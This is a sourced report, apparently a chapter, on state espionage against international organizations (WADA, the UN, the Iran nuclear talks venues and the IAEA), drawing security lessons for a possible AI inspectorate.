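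To get coverage, the hackers sent direct messages on Twitter to about 116 reporters and exchanged emails with about 70. In the emails, they asked only that a story name the Fancy Bears' Hack Team and that the reporter send them a link. Some reporters asked for exclusives, and the hackers promised to provide them. One reporter tried to arrange first refusal on all future leaks and suggested search terms for finding interesting documents in the stolen files.

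Stolen material from the other victims appeared over the next year: USADA's emails in October 2016, the CCES's in December, and IAAF and FIFA material in the summer of 2017. The hackers had entered the CCES's network in September, so they, or colleagues who handled publication, held that material for up to three months before using it. If nothing leaks after a break-in, an organization still cannot conclude that the hackers took nothing worth leaking.

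### Changes to ADAMS

WADA shut down every Rio account on 13 September 2016, the day it learned of the larger theft. It also closed dormant accounts, logged more user activity, and disabled self-service password resets. It hired the security firm Mandiant, which by early October had finished over 90 per cent of its analysis and had found no theft from ADAMS beyond the Rio data. From 2017 WADA upgraded the system's infrastructure and then began rebuilding the system, according to World ParaVolley's *WADA strengthens global anti-doping system*.

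The change most relevant to stolen passwords was two-factor authentication, which WADA introduced in July 2018 (WADA, *Why am I required to setup a two-factor authentication method?*). It adds a second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, to the password. At first it protected officials better than athletes. *Important changes for WADA ADAMS users* (2019), a notice from the International Judo Federation, lists it as mandatory for everyone except athletes, who could opt in unless the organization responsible for them required it. This rule would have required the IOC official in Rio to use it, but not necessarily Stepanova.

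In May 2025 WADA stopped sending the codes by text message. Athletes now receive them by email or generate them in an authenticator app, according to the *ADAMS Two-factor authentication (2FA) system Update Announcement* (2025) from ADOHK, Hong Kong's anti-doping organization. The app is much safer for someone in Stepanova's position, because a hacker who has broken into an athlete's inbox can read an emailed code. The hacker could also delete the warnings that ADAMS emails after an unusual login, which WADA describes in *What are Atypical Activity Emails*.

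### Speak Up

When the Stepanovs came forward, WADA had no formal programme for whistleblowers. Its board approved one in November 2016, three months after the break-in to Stepanova's account, and in March 2017 it opened a reporting channel called Speak Up. People can report through a website or phone app in English, French or Spanish, according to WADA (2021). They can give their names or remain anonymous.

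WADA's investigators first assess whether a report describes a possible breach of the rules. WADA may then pursue the case itself or pass it to the sport's federation without identifying the source, and investigators may ask the source for an interview, according to World ParaVolley's *Speaking Up* (2021). Anyone who reports is an informant. An informant who signs an agreement with WADA becomes a whistleblower and gains additional rights. The programme sets out the support, confidentiality, protection and reward that WADA will provide.

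A separate Confidential Information Unit has managed these sources since 2018, and has done so under a confidential source policy since 2022. Play the Game reported in 2024 that Speak Up received about 150 tips a year. That suggests people are willing to use the channel, but it is little evidence that the channel could withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

Speak Up removes the worst feature of the old system, under which WADA would have had to hand Stepanov's allegations to the organizations he was accusing. Forwarding a report still carries some risk, because a federation might guess the source from the details even if WADA removes the name. Speak Up would not have protected Stepanova in 2016, because the intruder opened her ordinary athlete's account, which she would have needed however carefully WADA had handled her testimony.

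How much WADA helps sources after they go public is disputed. Spencer Harris, a sport management professor and a friend of the Stepanovs, says WADA's investigators and their security consultant told the family to leave Germany for the United States and promised that WADA would take care of everything. In 2024 the family was still waiting for a decision on its 2016 asylum application. WADA would not discuss the case, citing confidentiality, and said it does everything it can for whistleblowers but is not a government or a police force. The Stepanovs declined to comment because they no longer believed telling their story would help.

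## American and British surveillance of UN delegations and the Secretary-General

American intelligence officers who spy on UN headquarters in New York are working in their own country, unlike the GRU officers in Rio, Lausanne and The Hague, whom local authorities could catch. Most of the public evidence about American and British surveillance of the UN comes from people inside those governments: a translator, a former cabinet minister, unnamed officials in Washington, and the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The two governments have mostly declined to comment, so the strength of each case depends on what the insider saw or copied.

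### A request for help before the Iraq vote

Early in 2003 the United States and Britain wanted a Security Council resolution authorising war with Iraq, and the outcome depended on a handful of undecided members. *U.S. plan to bug U.N. Security Council revealed* (McCullagh, 2003) reproduces a memo that Frank Koza of the NSA wrote on 31 January. Koza listed Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea as targets and asked for extra attention to Pakistan. He expected the work to peak in the middle of the following week, after Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the American case to the Council. He also wanted staff to search what the agency was already collecting on delegations outside the Council. The memo went to a friendly foreign agency as well, which turned out to be GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping service, and Koza asked recipients to alert any of their analysts who might have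 useful access.

Some readers doubted the memo at first because it contained British spellings such as "favourable". The Observer said it had changed the spelling for its British audience, according to *U.S. Spying on U.N.?* (2003). The newspaper had also checked the memo, as it described in a story that ran in South Africa as Mail & Guardian's *US dirty tricks to win vote on Iraq war* (2003). Three former intelligence operatives judged the memo authentic. The NSA's switchboard also connected a reporter to Koza's office, where an assistant confirmed that it was Koza's extension but said it was a wrong number after the reporter mentioned surveillance at the UN.

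Two details in the coverage are less reliable than the memo. The Observer named Mexico as a target and left out Bulgaria, perhaps because its reporters were thinking of the six undecided delegations rather than Koza's list. It also said that the NSA was tapping delegates' home telephones, based on its reading of the phrase "domestic comms", which could equally mean communications inside the countries concerned.

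The White House and the State Department declined to comment. Several of the diplomats were untroubled by the surveillance, according to CBS News' *Spy On The Wall Treatment A Given*. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, called it part of the job, and his Bulgarian colleague said, "It's almost an offense if they don't listen."

### The case against Katharine Gun

Katharine Gun, a 29-year-old GCHQ translator, leaked the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Drops Case Against Translator*. She later wrote in Daily Maverick that she had passed it to The Observer through a contact because she thought it illegal and immoral to use intelligence to gather votes for the war. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act in November 2003, and she faced up to two years in prison. The case ended on 25 February 2004, when prosecutors offered no evidence at an early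 hearing in the Crown Court.

The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, gave the official explanation in the House of Lords the next day (Hansard, 2004). Prosecutors still thought Gun had, on the face of it, clearly broken the law. But they had concluded they could not disprove a defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Goldsmith would not say why, because the reasons involved intelligence.

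Many people suspected that prosecutors had really dropped the case to keep Goldsmith's own advice on the legality of the war secret. Gun's lawyers had asked to see it on 24 February, and a trial might have made it public. The Director of Public Prosecutions, Ken Macdonald, said his office had decided to drop the case before that request arrived. Hansard records that the Solicitor General, Harriet Harman, told the Commons that prosecutors had not acted in anticipation of such a request either. She agreed that prosecutors had already known in November that Gun might plead necessity, but she did not explain what had changed since then. Gun writes that, sixteen years later, Macdonald gave national security as the reason. His two explanations may be compatible, if prosecutors could have answered her defence only by revealing secrets in court.

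Gun's prosecution settled whether the document she leaked was genuine. An opposition spokesman noted that nobody disputed what she had done, and a government is unlikely to charge someone with leaking a forgery. But no court considered whether the surveillance was lawful or had even taken place. Statewatch's *Britain spied on UN allies over war vote* cites a report in The Observer that GCHQ had acted on the American request, but the British government did not confirm this.

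How much the operation helped is also unclear. According to an NSA document that Snowden leaked, intercepts were a key influence on American negotiating tactics at the UN over Iraq, and diplomats learned from them in advance that they had a majority for a resolution. That cannot have been the resolution Koza was working on, because its sponsors abandoned it in March 2003 without a vote.

### Transcripts of Kofi Annan's calls

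On 26 February, the day after Gun's case collapsed, the BBC asked Clare Short, Britain's international development secretary until 2003, to comment on it. She said that Britain had also been spying on the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan.

In *What happened when I told the truth about Kofi Annan*, Short (2004), a former British minister, recalled that British intelligence had circulated transcripts of Annan's conversations, along with draft papers, since at least 1997, when her government took office. Once, while she was a minister, a senior intelligence official came to see her privately after she had telephoned Annan from Kigali. The service had evidently recorded and studied her call too, because the official told her she had mentioned something to Annan that she could have known only from earlier transcripts, and asked her to be more careful.

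Tony Blair, the prime minister, called Short's statement "deeply irresponsible". He refused to comment on the work of the security services and told reporters not to take his refusal as a sign that she was right, according to Grice and Russell. He added that Britain acted within domestic and international law. That amounts to a denial only if he accepted the UN's view that bugging the Secretary-General is illegal, and he did not say whether he accepted it. The cabinet secretary, Sir Andrew Turnbull, wrote to Short with threats that included prosecution, but nothing came of them.

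Short had strong political reasons to embarrass Blair, since she thought he had taken the country to war by deceit. But she was a direct witness who had read the reports as part of her job. The press reported a bug in Annan's office, but she described only the intelligence itself, not how the service obtained it. The draft papers suggest that the service had some source besides his telephone.

Others soon made similar claims. Richard Butler, who had led the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, said that the United States, Britain, France and Russia had all monitored his calls, and that he left the building when he wanted to speak privately. DW's *U.N. Spy Allegations Widen* (2004) cited unnamed sources who said that the phone of his successor, Hans Blix, had also been bugged.

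Annan's spokesman said in a statement from the United Nations (2004) that the UN "would be disappointed if this were true". He also called the practice illegal and said the UN would step up its technical precautions, according to UN News' *If reports that UN was bugged prove true practice must stop*. The UN had a suspect in New York but no device. Later that year, workmen renovating the UN's Geneva office found a sophisticated listening device in the Salon Français, a room where Annan had met the presidents of France and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. UN News' *UN Geneva office bugged* reported that December that an investigation could not establish who had put it there.

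### The nuclear agency's director

In the same month, the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepted phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, and Iranian diplomats. *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) relied on three unnamed American officials. Administration officials were searching the transcripts for material that would help remove ElBaradei, who had questioned American intelligence on Iraq and was taking a cautious line on Iran.

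The transcripts of ElBaradei's calls contained nothing improper. Some in the administration thought he sounded too soft on the Iranians because he was trying to help them through a diplomatic crisis. Others saw only routine diplomatic calls. The NSA said it had no information to provide, and the CIA refused to comment. The IAEA's spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, said, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on."

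The United States may have intercepted ElBaradei's calls by monitoring the Iranian diplomats he spoke to, rather than his own telephone. All the calls that the officials described were with Iranian diplomats, whom any American agency interested in Iran's nuclear programme would want to hear. But officials then used the material against ElBaradei, which is harder to explain as gathering intelligence on Iran. Iran also obtained confidential IAEA documents, so the IAEA was exposed both to the state it was inspecting and to one of its main funders.

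A member of an organization can use what it learns in ways that an outside hacker cannot. Washington needed the votes of a little over a third of the IAEA's 35-member board to block ElBaradei's reappointment. In 2002 it had forced out José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, by canvassing that organization's members and winning a narrow vote. But it could not find a rival willing to stand against ElBaradei, who was unopposed for a third term, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*.

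### What the NSA's own documents added

Snowden's documents, which the press began to publish in 2013, included internal NSA status reports. *Codename 'Apalachee'* (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2013), an article for Der Spiegel, describes one from June 2012 in which NSA staff celebrated "a new access to internal United Nations communication". The NSA had also broken the encryption on the UN's videoconferences. In just under three weeks, the number of communications it had decrypted rose from 12 to 458.

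The NSA kept a team at the UN whose members posed as diplomats, and sent reinforcements before each session of the General Assembly. A chart from April 2013 ranked intelligence priorities from 1, the highest, to 5. Arms control at the IAEA was a 1, foreign policy at the UN was a 2, and human rights and war crimes were a 3. In 2011, the NSA caught China spying on the UN and tapped into what the Chinese were collecting. A second government can therefore obtain an organization's secrets by spying on the government that stole them.

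The NSA also targeted the European Union's mission to the UN. When the mission moved to new offices in 2012, the agency obtained the floor plans and enlarged the parts that showed the data servers. A 2010 document recorded that the agency had bugged the mission and copied hard disks there. If the agency lost access to either the mission or the EU's Washington embassy, it could get back in through the private network that connected the two.

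The 2009 State Department directive on UN officials instructed some American diplomats to collect the officials' passwords, biometric data, duty rosters, and credit card and frequent-flier numbers (IPS, 2013). Rosters and travel accounts show where an official goes and could help an analyst work out whom the official meets. When the directive leaked in 2010, the department said it was only helping other agencies.

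*Documents portray an insatiable, unstoppable NSA* (The New York Times, November 2013) reported that the NSA had intercepted Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's talking points before he met President Obama that April. Agency staff listed the interception as an "operational highlight", though the reporter struggled to see what advantage it could have given the president.

*NSA spied on UN Secretary General, Merkel* (Chase, 2016) reported that further documents WikiLeaks published in February 2016 included an intercepted exchange between Ban and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. According to IBTimes UK's *WikiLeaks*, Ban told Merkel that the new American administration would be "very engaging and proactive" on climate change and that the EU should prepare the ground for a deal at the 2009 UN talks. If genuine, the document records what was said in a conversation, which Koza's memo could not.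 But WikiLeaks does not name its sources, so an outsider cannot trace this document as easily as one of Snowden's. The document also does not establish that the NSA tapped Ban's line, since the agency could have been listening to Merkel's.

### What the American assurances covered

The White House did not dispute the Spiegel report in detail. A spokeswoman said that the United States would reply through diplomatic channels and that it gathered intelligence abroad "just like any other nation". Two weeks earlier, Obama had told reporters that the NSA was interested only in preventing terrorist attacks, a claim that is incompatible with decrypting UN videoconferences.

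In October 2013 the UN said it had received American assurances that its communications "are not and will not be monitored". SecurityWeek reported that the UN's spokesman would not say whether the United States had eavesdropped on Ban in the past. An American official, speaking anonymously, made a narrower promise that the United States was not conducting electronic surveillance targeting UN headquarters in New York. That wording does not cover the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna, the national delegations, or conversations that an agency picks up while targeting the other party.

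According to Daily Sabah's *UN expresses concern to AT&T on reported wiretapping* (2015), the UN raised the matter again in August 2015, this time with its supplier AT&T, after the press revealed the tap on its internet line. The tap dated from 2012, before the United States made its promise, and the NSA files behind the story end in 2013, so this evidence does not show whether the United States kept that promise.

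### Advantages of the host state

The NSA reached the UN's traffic with a court order, whereas an outside attacker would have to get into the organization's network and stay there unnoticed. emptywheel's *What's a Little (or a Lot) Cooperation Among Spies?* (2015) quotes the agency's newsletter of April 2012, which describes how its engineers and the telephone company arranged to deliver 700 megabits per second from the fibre-optic ring serving the UN. The order allowed the NSA to take everything, but the agency had to filter the traffic because the full volume would have flooded its database within hours.

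The newsletter appeared two months before the celebratory report on new access to UN communications, and both describe work by Blarney, an NSA programme that collects under such court orders. The tap probably gave the codebreakers access to the videoconferences, although no published document states this directly.

Emptywheel also points out that AT&T had little choice about the tap itself. American law treats foreign diplomats as legitimate targets of surveillance, so any company that carried the UN's traffic would have had to obey the order. To protect its traffic, the UN would have needed encryption that the United States could not break, rather than a more protective American supplier.

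The host country can also obtain a building's plans, and its officers can work around the site without fear of arrest. It can openly put pressure on suppliers, as the United States has done with sanctions that affect companies serving the International Criminal Court.

This would matter to an AI inspectorate because the countries with the largest AI companies would probably be among its main funders, and one of them might host it. An employee who reported a violation by telephone could then be using a network controlled by the government whose companies the inspectors were checking. Short's experience in Kigali is a warning, because surveillance aimed at the head of an organization also captures the people who call.

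### Common practice and the law

Defenders of this surveillance argue that every government does it and that it is useful. The UN has conceded much of the first point. Its spokeswoman said in 2015 that surveillance there was "nothing new, unfortunately", according to Total Telecom's *UN to quiz AT&T over spying report*. On the second, NSA documents describe Blarney as one of the top sources for the president's daily intelligence briefing, but that is the agency's own assessment, and the known results are mixed. Washington did not get its Iraq resolution or remove ElBaradei. John Wolf, who had been the State Department's senior nonproliferation official until that June, told Linzer that campaigns others saw as spiteful had soured the atmosphere even where American concerns were well founded.

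The UN's objection rests mainly on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. *Alleged Monitoring of United Nations Telephone Calls* (Kirgis, 2004) sets out the relevant texts without deciding whether the monitoring was legal. The convention makes UN premises inviolable and protects the UN's property and assets, "wherever located and by whomsoever held", from search and any other form of interference. It does not mention intercepting calls, but it gives the UN the right to use codes and couriers, which implies that states expected its communications to be private. The UN Charter also obliges members not to try to influence UN staff in their work.

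The clause of the 1947 Headquarters Agreement that Kirgis quotes bars American officials from entering the headquarters district to perform official duties without the Secretary-General's consent. Some press accounts describe a broader commitment, such as DW's 2013 report that the United States had agreed with the UN to refrain from covert operations. Tapping a cable outside the district doesn't require entering it, so the broader wording of the 1946 convention gives the UN a better argument, provided that messages on a supplier's equipment count as the UN's property.

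The United States might reply that Congress approved the Headquarters Agreement on condition that nothing in it weakened the country's right to protect its security. Kirgis explains that Congress was mainly concerned with the movements of UN personnel and visitors outside the district, though the wording allows a broader reading. Even on that reading, the condition would not affect American duties under the convention or the Charter, which are separate treaties.

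The General Assembly can settle the question by asking the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the convention, which would bind the parties under the convention's terms. But a majority of governments would have to vote for the request, and many may not want a court to examine how they collect intelligence.

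## Duqu 2.0 and the venues of the Iran nuclear talks

In the early spring of 2015, an employee of Kaspersky Lab, a security company in Moscow, tested a new detection program on an office computer that he assumed was clean. The program found malware, and the company later worked out that the intruders had been in its network for more than six months. Kaspersky then searched its customers' computers for the same malware. The few victims included luxury hotels in Europe that hosted negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

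At those talks, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States were offering Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The negotiators also argued over whether inspectors could visit Iranian military sites. Like every inspectorate, the delegates faced the problem of doing confidential work in buildings whose computers, cameras and telephones belonged to someone else.

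### Tracing the hotels

Kaspersky's researchers watched the intruders for a while instead of removing them at once, to learn what they were after. The Dutch gave up that chance in The Hague by stepping in early. The code closely resembled Duqu, a spying program that researchers had first identified in 2011, so Kaspersky called the new version Duqu 2.0. The company then checked its 270,000 corporate customers, including thousands of hotels, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Spy Virus Linked to Israel Targeted Hotels Used for Iran Nuclear Talks* (Entous and Yadron, 2015).

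The first infected hotel was a well-known venue for the talks. Costin Raiu, who led the research, had read in the Journal that Israel was spying on the negotiations, so he was already inclined to see a connection. He connected the second hotel to the talks only a couple of weeks after finding it, when he learned that the negotiators would meet there. In both hotels, the malware had arrived two to three weeks before the delegates. A partner company ran its own tests and found a third hotel that seemed to have been infected in 2014.

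The second hotel is the best evidence that the attackers were after the talks, because Raiu's team found the malware before it knew that the hotel was a venue. Nextgov's *Spies Hacked Iran Nuclear Talk Hotels* (2015) retells the story as if the meeting had already taken place, which would make the find less striking, but the Journal got its account from Raiu himself. Chance is an unlikely explanation either way, because Kaspersky estimated that Duqu 2.0 had fewer than 100 victims worldwide, and the thousands of other hotels it tested were clean. But Kaspersky could test only some of the world's hotels and may have missed other venues.

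The timing also suggests that the attackers knew weeks in advance where the delegates would meet. They may have had another source for the schedule, or guessed, since the talks kept returning to a few hotels. Entous and Yadron list six venues in Geneva, Lausanne, Montreux, Vienna and Munich. Kaspersky declined to say which three it had found infected.

The public might never have heard about the hotels if the attackers had not broken into Kaspersky Lab. The company concluded in *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* that the attackers mainly wanted to study its technology and research, and that they took a huge gamble by breaking into a security firm.

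### Zero-days, memory and a stolen certificate

The attack on Kaspersky began with an employee in a small Asia-Pacific office, probably through a spear-phishing email. Kaspersky could not be sure, because someone had wiped the mailbox and browsing history on one of the first infected machines. Those machines had every available security update, so Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had used a zero-day. It suspected as many as three, according to Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015). One apparently turned an ordinary employee's account into an administrator's. Another let the attackers run code at the deepest level of Windows, where they could get around Kaspersky's antivirus checks. Microsoft fixed that flaw on 9 June 2015, the day before Kaspersky disclosed the attack.

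Security software often looks for suspicious files on a computer's disk. Duqu 2.0 left very little there because it ran almost entirely in memory, which a computer clears when it restarts. Restarting a machine removed the malware, but often not for long, because the attackers controlled servers that manage an office network and kept sending a small version of the malware from them to the other computers. This version did little more than preserve the attackers' access. On machines that interested them, the attackers installed a much larger package, which could draw on more than 100 spying tools. They also changed the encryption and file names from one attack to the next, so finding one infection gave a security company little help in finding others.

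The attackers had another way back in if a victim restarted every infected machine at once. Kaspersky Lab's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module* describes a driver, a small program that runs inside the operating system, that they installed on machines connecting the office network to the internet. When they sent it a secret keyword, it let their traffic through, disguised as ordinary encrypted web browsing. The 64-bit versions of Windows require a driver to carry a valid digital signature, which is supposed to prove who made it. This driver was signed with a certificate belonging to Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that manufactures iPhones. Kaspersky knew of no other malware signed with that certificate, which suggests that the attackers had stolen it themselves and were not sharing it, though Kaspersky had no confirmation that anyone had broken into Foxconn.

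The group probably broke into some of its victims mainly to attack others. Kaspersky calls these "utilitarian" targets and cites a Hungarian company that issued digital certificates, which the group broke into in 2011. Symantec's *Duqu 2.0* lists two telecoms operators and a maker of electronic equipment among the later victims. An international organization could therefore be put at risk by a break-in at a manufacturer it has never dealt with.

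The group may also have attacked an international organization directly. Kaspersky mentions a June 2014 attack on a prominent one, which it does not name. The malware was different, but its control server resembled Duqu's, and the attackers used a zero-day that may also have helped install Duqu 2.0. Kaspersky thought that the same group might have been running a parallel project.

### What a spy can get from a hotel

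Kaspersky did not know what the attackers had taken from the hotels, and it has published far less about how they got in than it did about the attack on its own network. The malware's tools show only what the attackers could have done. One tool compressed video, possibly from security cameras, and others targeted telephones and Wi-Fi networks. The attackers could also have listened through microphones in lifts, computers and alarm systems. They seem to have reached the front-desk computers, where they could have looked up delegates' room numbers. The hotels' video and audio conference systems may also have been targets, according to Global Voices' *Stuxnet-Like Digital Attack on Iran Nuclear Talks May Have Come from Israel* (2015).

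The Conversation's *When secret government talks are hacked it shows no one is secure* contrasts traditional room bugging, which Iraq had used against UN inspectors, with Duqu 2.0, which could turn a hotel's own equipment into a listening device. A technician sweeping a suite for hidden microphones may find nothing wrong, because the desk telephone and corridor camera are supposed to be there.

A hotel's front desk may be the most useful target for a spy who wants to identify people. A delegate's room number shows which telephone to listen to, and corridor video shows who visited. Encrypting everything on a laptop does not protect the delegate from either.

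*Israel denies spying on Iran talks hotels* (Chanda, 2015) reports that an American spokesman was confident there had been no security breach, and that an Iranian negotiator said his side had kept its secrets. Both may have been right about their own documents, but it is hard to see how either could have ruled out an overheard conversation in a lift. A senior American official was more cautious, saying that "nothing ever stays completely secret". Rappler reported that Iran also asked Austria for tighter security at the venues, including better cyber protection, and asked both host countries for the results of their investigations.

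### Two investigations, no culprit

Swiss prosecutors, acting on a report from Swiss intelligence, were already investigating when Kaspersky published its findings. On 6 May 2015 the government allowed them to open a case on suspicion that foreign spies were operating illegally in Switzerland, and six days later they searched a Geneva hotel and seized computer equipment. Federal Times identified the venue as the Hotel President Wilson.

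The Swiss attorney general's office halted its investigation in November 2016, after 18 months. Investigators had found espionage malware on many of the hotel's computers, both servers and the machines connected to them, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*. The Local's *Malware used to spy on Iran talks in Geneva* (2016) reported that they could not establish who was responsible.

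This was official confirmation that somebody had spied on a venue of the talks. It supports Kaspersky's account but does not fully corroborate it. Kaspersky never named the three hotels it described, so outsiders cannot be certain that the one in Geneva was among them. The Swiss intelligence report may also have drawn on Kaspersky's discovery, which the company had made only weeks earlier.

A criminal case needs a suspect, and investigators can rarely identify one from infected computers. Swissinfo's *Swiss close investigation into cyber attack on defence firm* describes the same outcome in the case of Ruag, a state-owned arms company, even though the Swiss press had reported that the attack came from Russia. American prosecutors could name GRU officers because they had evidence of what individual officers had searched for and where they had flown. No comparable evidence about the people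 behind Duqu 2.0 is public.

Austria's domestic intelligence service, then called the BVT, looked into the Palais Coburg, the Vienna hotel where many rounds of the talks took place. Its officers planned first to contact Kaspersky and visit the hotel, according to a newspaper article reproduced in Hübner (2015), *Hackerangriff auf die Iran-Gespräche*, a parliamentary question to the interior minister. Iran's chief negotiator and a senior EU diplomat were meeting at the hotel on the day Austria confirmed its inquiry. The members of parliament who submitted the question asked in July how far the investigation had got and which foreign service it pointed to. Austria does not appear to have announced a result.

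### The case for blaming Israel

Duqu 2.0 almost certainly came from the makers of the original Duqu. Both programs logged their activity as code numbers instead of readable text, an unusual method, and many of the numbers were identical. Nobody had published the original source code, so Kaspersky concluded that the same people wrote both programs or that the two groups were working together. Boldizsár Bencsáth, a Hungarian researcher who helped discover the first Duqu, estimated that ten people would need more than two years to produce such a good imitation. Symantec, an American competitor of Kaspersky, agreed that the new program had evolved from the old one.

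It is harder to establish who wrote the original Duqu. Former American officials told Entous and Yadron that US intelligence agencies regarded Duqu infections as Israeli operations. In logs from 2011, the attackers appeared to start their week on Sunday, work less on Fridays and take Saturdays off, and dates in the code pointed to a time zone that includes Israel. Such clues can mislead, as the makers of Duqu 2.0 falsified the dates in their programs and planted references to Chinese and Romanian hackers. But keeping up a false working week would have taken far more effort than planting a misleading word in the code.

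The targets are also consistent with an Israeli operation. Kaspersky believed that the group's main purpose since 2011 had been to spy on Iran's nuclear programme, and it found a similar attack connected with the 70th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz, which world leaders attended. Israel's government strongly opposed a deal with Iran. In March 2015, the Journal reported that senior American officials had learned the previous year that Israel was spying on the talks. But many other governments, including the seven taking part, also wanted to know what the negotiators were saying. The United States is a less likely author, because one victim was infected by both Duqu and the Equation Group, a hacking operation that researchers widely link to the NSA. Kaspersky took this as a sign that the two were competitors.

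Kaspersky did not name Israel but hinted at it. It titled a draft of its report "The Duqu Bet", after the second letter of the Hebrew alphabet, and changed the title before publication but left "Duqu Bet" in a picture caption. Some readers may distrust a Moscow company on a subject in which Russia had a stake. They can rely on Symantec and Bencsáth instead for claims about the code, but they mostly have to rely on Kaspersky for claims about the hotels, apart from the Swiss finding in Geneva.

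Israel's deputy foreign minister, Tzipi Hotovely, said the reports of Israeli involvement were baseless. Radio Zamaneh's *Israeli military denies role in alleged espionage at nuclear talks* reports that the defence ministry also denied any part, but added that if the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had been involved, it had not told the ministry. Israeli officials had previously denied spying on the United States and other allies while acknowledging that they watched Iranians closely. Those two statements are hard to reconcile at a negotiation, where anyone who listens to the Iranians will also hear the Americans talking to them.

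In June 2015, the FBI was reviewing Kaspersky's analysis but had not confirmed it. RFE/RL's *Israel Denies Spying On Iran Nuclear Talks* noted that nobody had directly accused Israel, and no government is known to have published a finding against Israel since. Israel remains the most likely culprit, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence against the GRU in The Hague.

### Working in other people's buildings

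When inspectors travel, negotiate or interview a source, they do sensitive work outside their organization's own network, in buildings it cannot secure. A friendly country offers less protection than it might seem to. A ministerial reply published by the Austrian Parliament describes security measures for official trips that depend partly on a rating of the destination. Switzerland and Austria would probably do well in most such ratings, but Geneva and Vienna attract spies because so much diplomacy takes place there.

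Choosing a venue at the last minute would help against attackers who need two or three weeks to prepare, but less so if they had already broken into all the hotels that an organization normally uses. Staff can also bring their own internet connection and leave their phones outside the room, which protects what they say but does not hide that they met. If an inspector interviewed an employee of an AI company in a hotel, a government might be able to identify the employee from just the guest list and an hour of lobby video.

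## How an inspected state obtained the nuclear inspectorate's files

Iranian officials had apparently been reading IAEA inspectors' papers on Iran's nuclear programme a decade before the makers of Duqu 2.0 infected hotels to learn what diplomats were saying about it. Iran could use the papers to prepare its answers to the inspectors, so an AI inspectorate would have good reason to fear a similar loss.

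### Unattended laptops and an old server

In early 2011, IAEA inspectors reported "unusual events" involving phones and laptops that they had left unattended while touring sites in Iran. According to Associated Press' *Diplomats* (2011), the agency was investigating whether Iranian officials had hacked the devices to look for confidential information. One diplomat said that something had certainly happened in some cases, but others were only suppositions. The diplomats spoke anonymously about an unfinished inquiry, so their account is weak evidence that Iran obtained anything. But it does show how easy a close-access operation can be for an inspected state. The inspectors brought their laptops into Iran, so Iran would not have needed to send a team abroad, as the GRU did when it flew four men and an antenna to The Hague.

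On 25 November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo, Persian for "swallow", published contact details for more than 100 scientists who had worked with the IAEA. An IAEA spokesperson quoted in DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) said the data came from an old server that the agency had shut down some time earlier. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) added that nobody had wiped the server, and that the group made vague threats against scientists who did not sign a petition for an IAEA investigation of Dimona, Israel's nuclear site. If the hackers got in after the shutdown, wiping the server when it was retired would have prevented the theft.

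Four days later Parastoo published more data and claimed to hold confidential inspection documents and satellite images. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, was confident that nobody had stolen sensitive information about inspections, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*. Recorded Future lists the second release as confirmed by officials on 30 November, but The Forward reported that the IAEA declined to comment that day. The main evidence that Parastoo held the confidential material is therefore its own claim. The group's name and demands suited Iran, but they do not show that it worked for the Iranian government.

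### The papers in the Tehran archive

Better evidence came from Iran's own files. On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Israel's Mossad broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran. They took more than 100,000 documents about the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s. Iran denies that it ever had such a programme.

On 25 May 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the haul included confidential IAEA papers. Iranian intelligence had obtained internal IAEA reports and circulated them among senior officials between 2004 and 2006, according to Ynetnews' *Iran used classified UN records to skirt scrutiny of nuclear program*, which relays the Journal's account. Some of the papers had notes in Persian.

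The most detailed example concerns Arak, the site of a heavy-water reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons. On 19 May 2004, three days before an IAEA inspection there, Iranian intelligence sent senior officials an internal IAEA report on the site. The report contained satellite images, evidence from open sources and 18 questions the inspectors planned to ask. One recipient was the defence minister, Ali Shamkhani.

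Iran's foreign minister called the story lies. On 31 May 2022, Israeli prime minister Naftali Bennett responded by giving some of the documents to the press. Associated Press' *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022) describes a 2004 memo that accompanied "27 pages of classified IAEA documents", sent to prepare for an inspection at Arak. A 2006 memo offered a translation of a "highly confidential" IAEA report on the "green salt" project, which the United States considered part of a weapons programme.

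The reporters could not immediately authenticate the documents, and Israel had a reason to release them at that time because it opposed the Biden administration's attempt to revive the 2015 nuclear deal. Yoel Guzansky, an Israeli specialist on Iran, thought the release was meant to influence Washington. The documents may still be genuine, but outsiders saw only what Israel chose to show them.

Israel thus obtained IAEA papers without breaking into the agency, much as the NSA had tapped what China was collecting at the UN.

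### The agency's own finding

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work and its cooperation with inspectors. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, went to member states on 31 May 2025. The director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in it that there was "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential IAEA documents. He warned that this could undermine safeguards in Iran, which check that the country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

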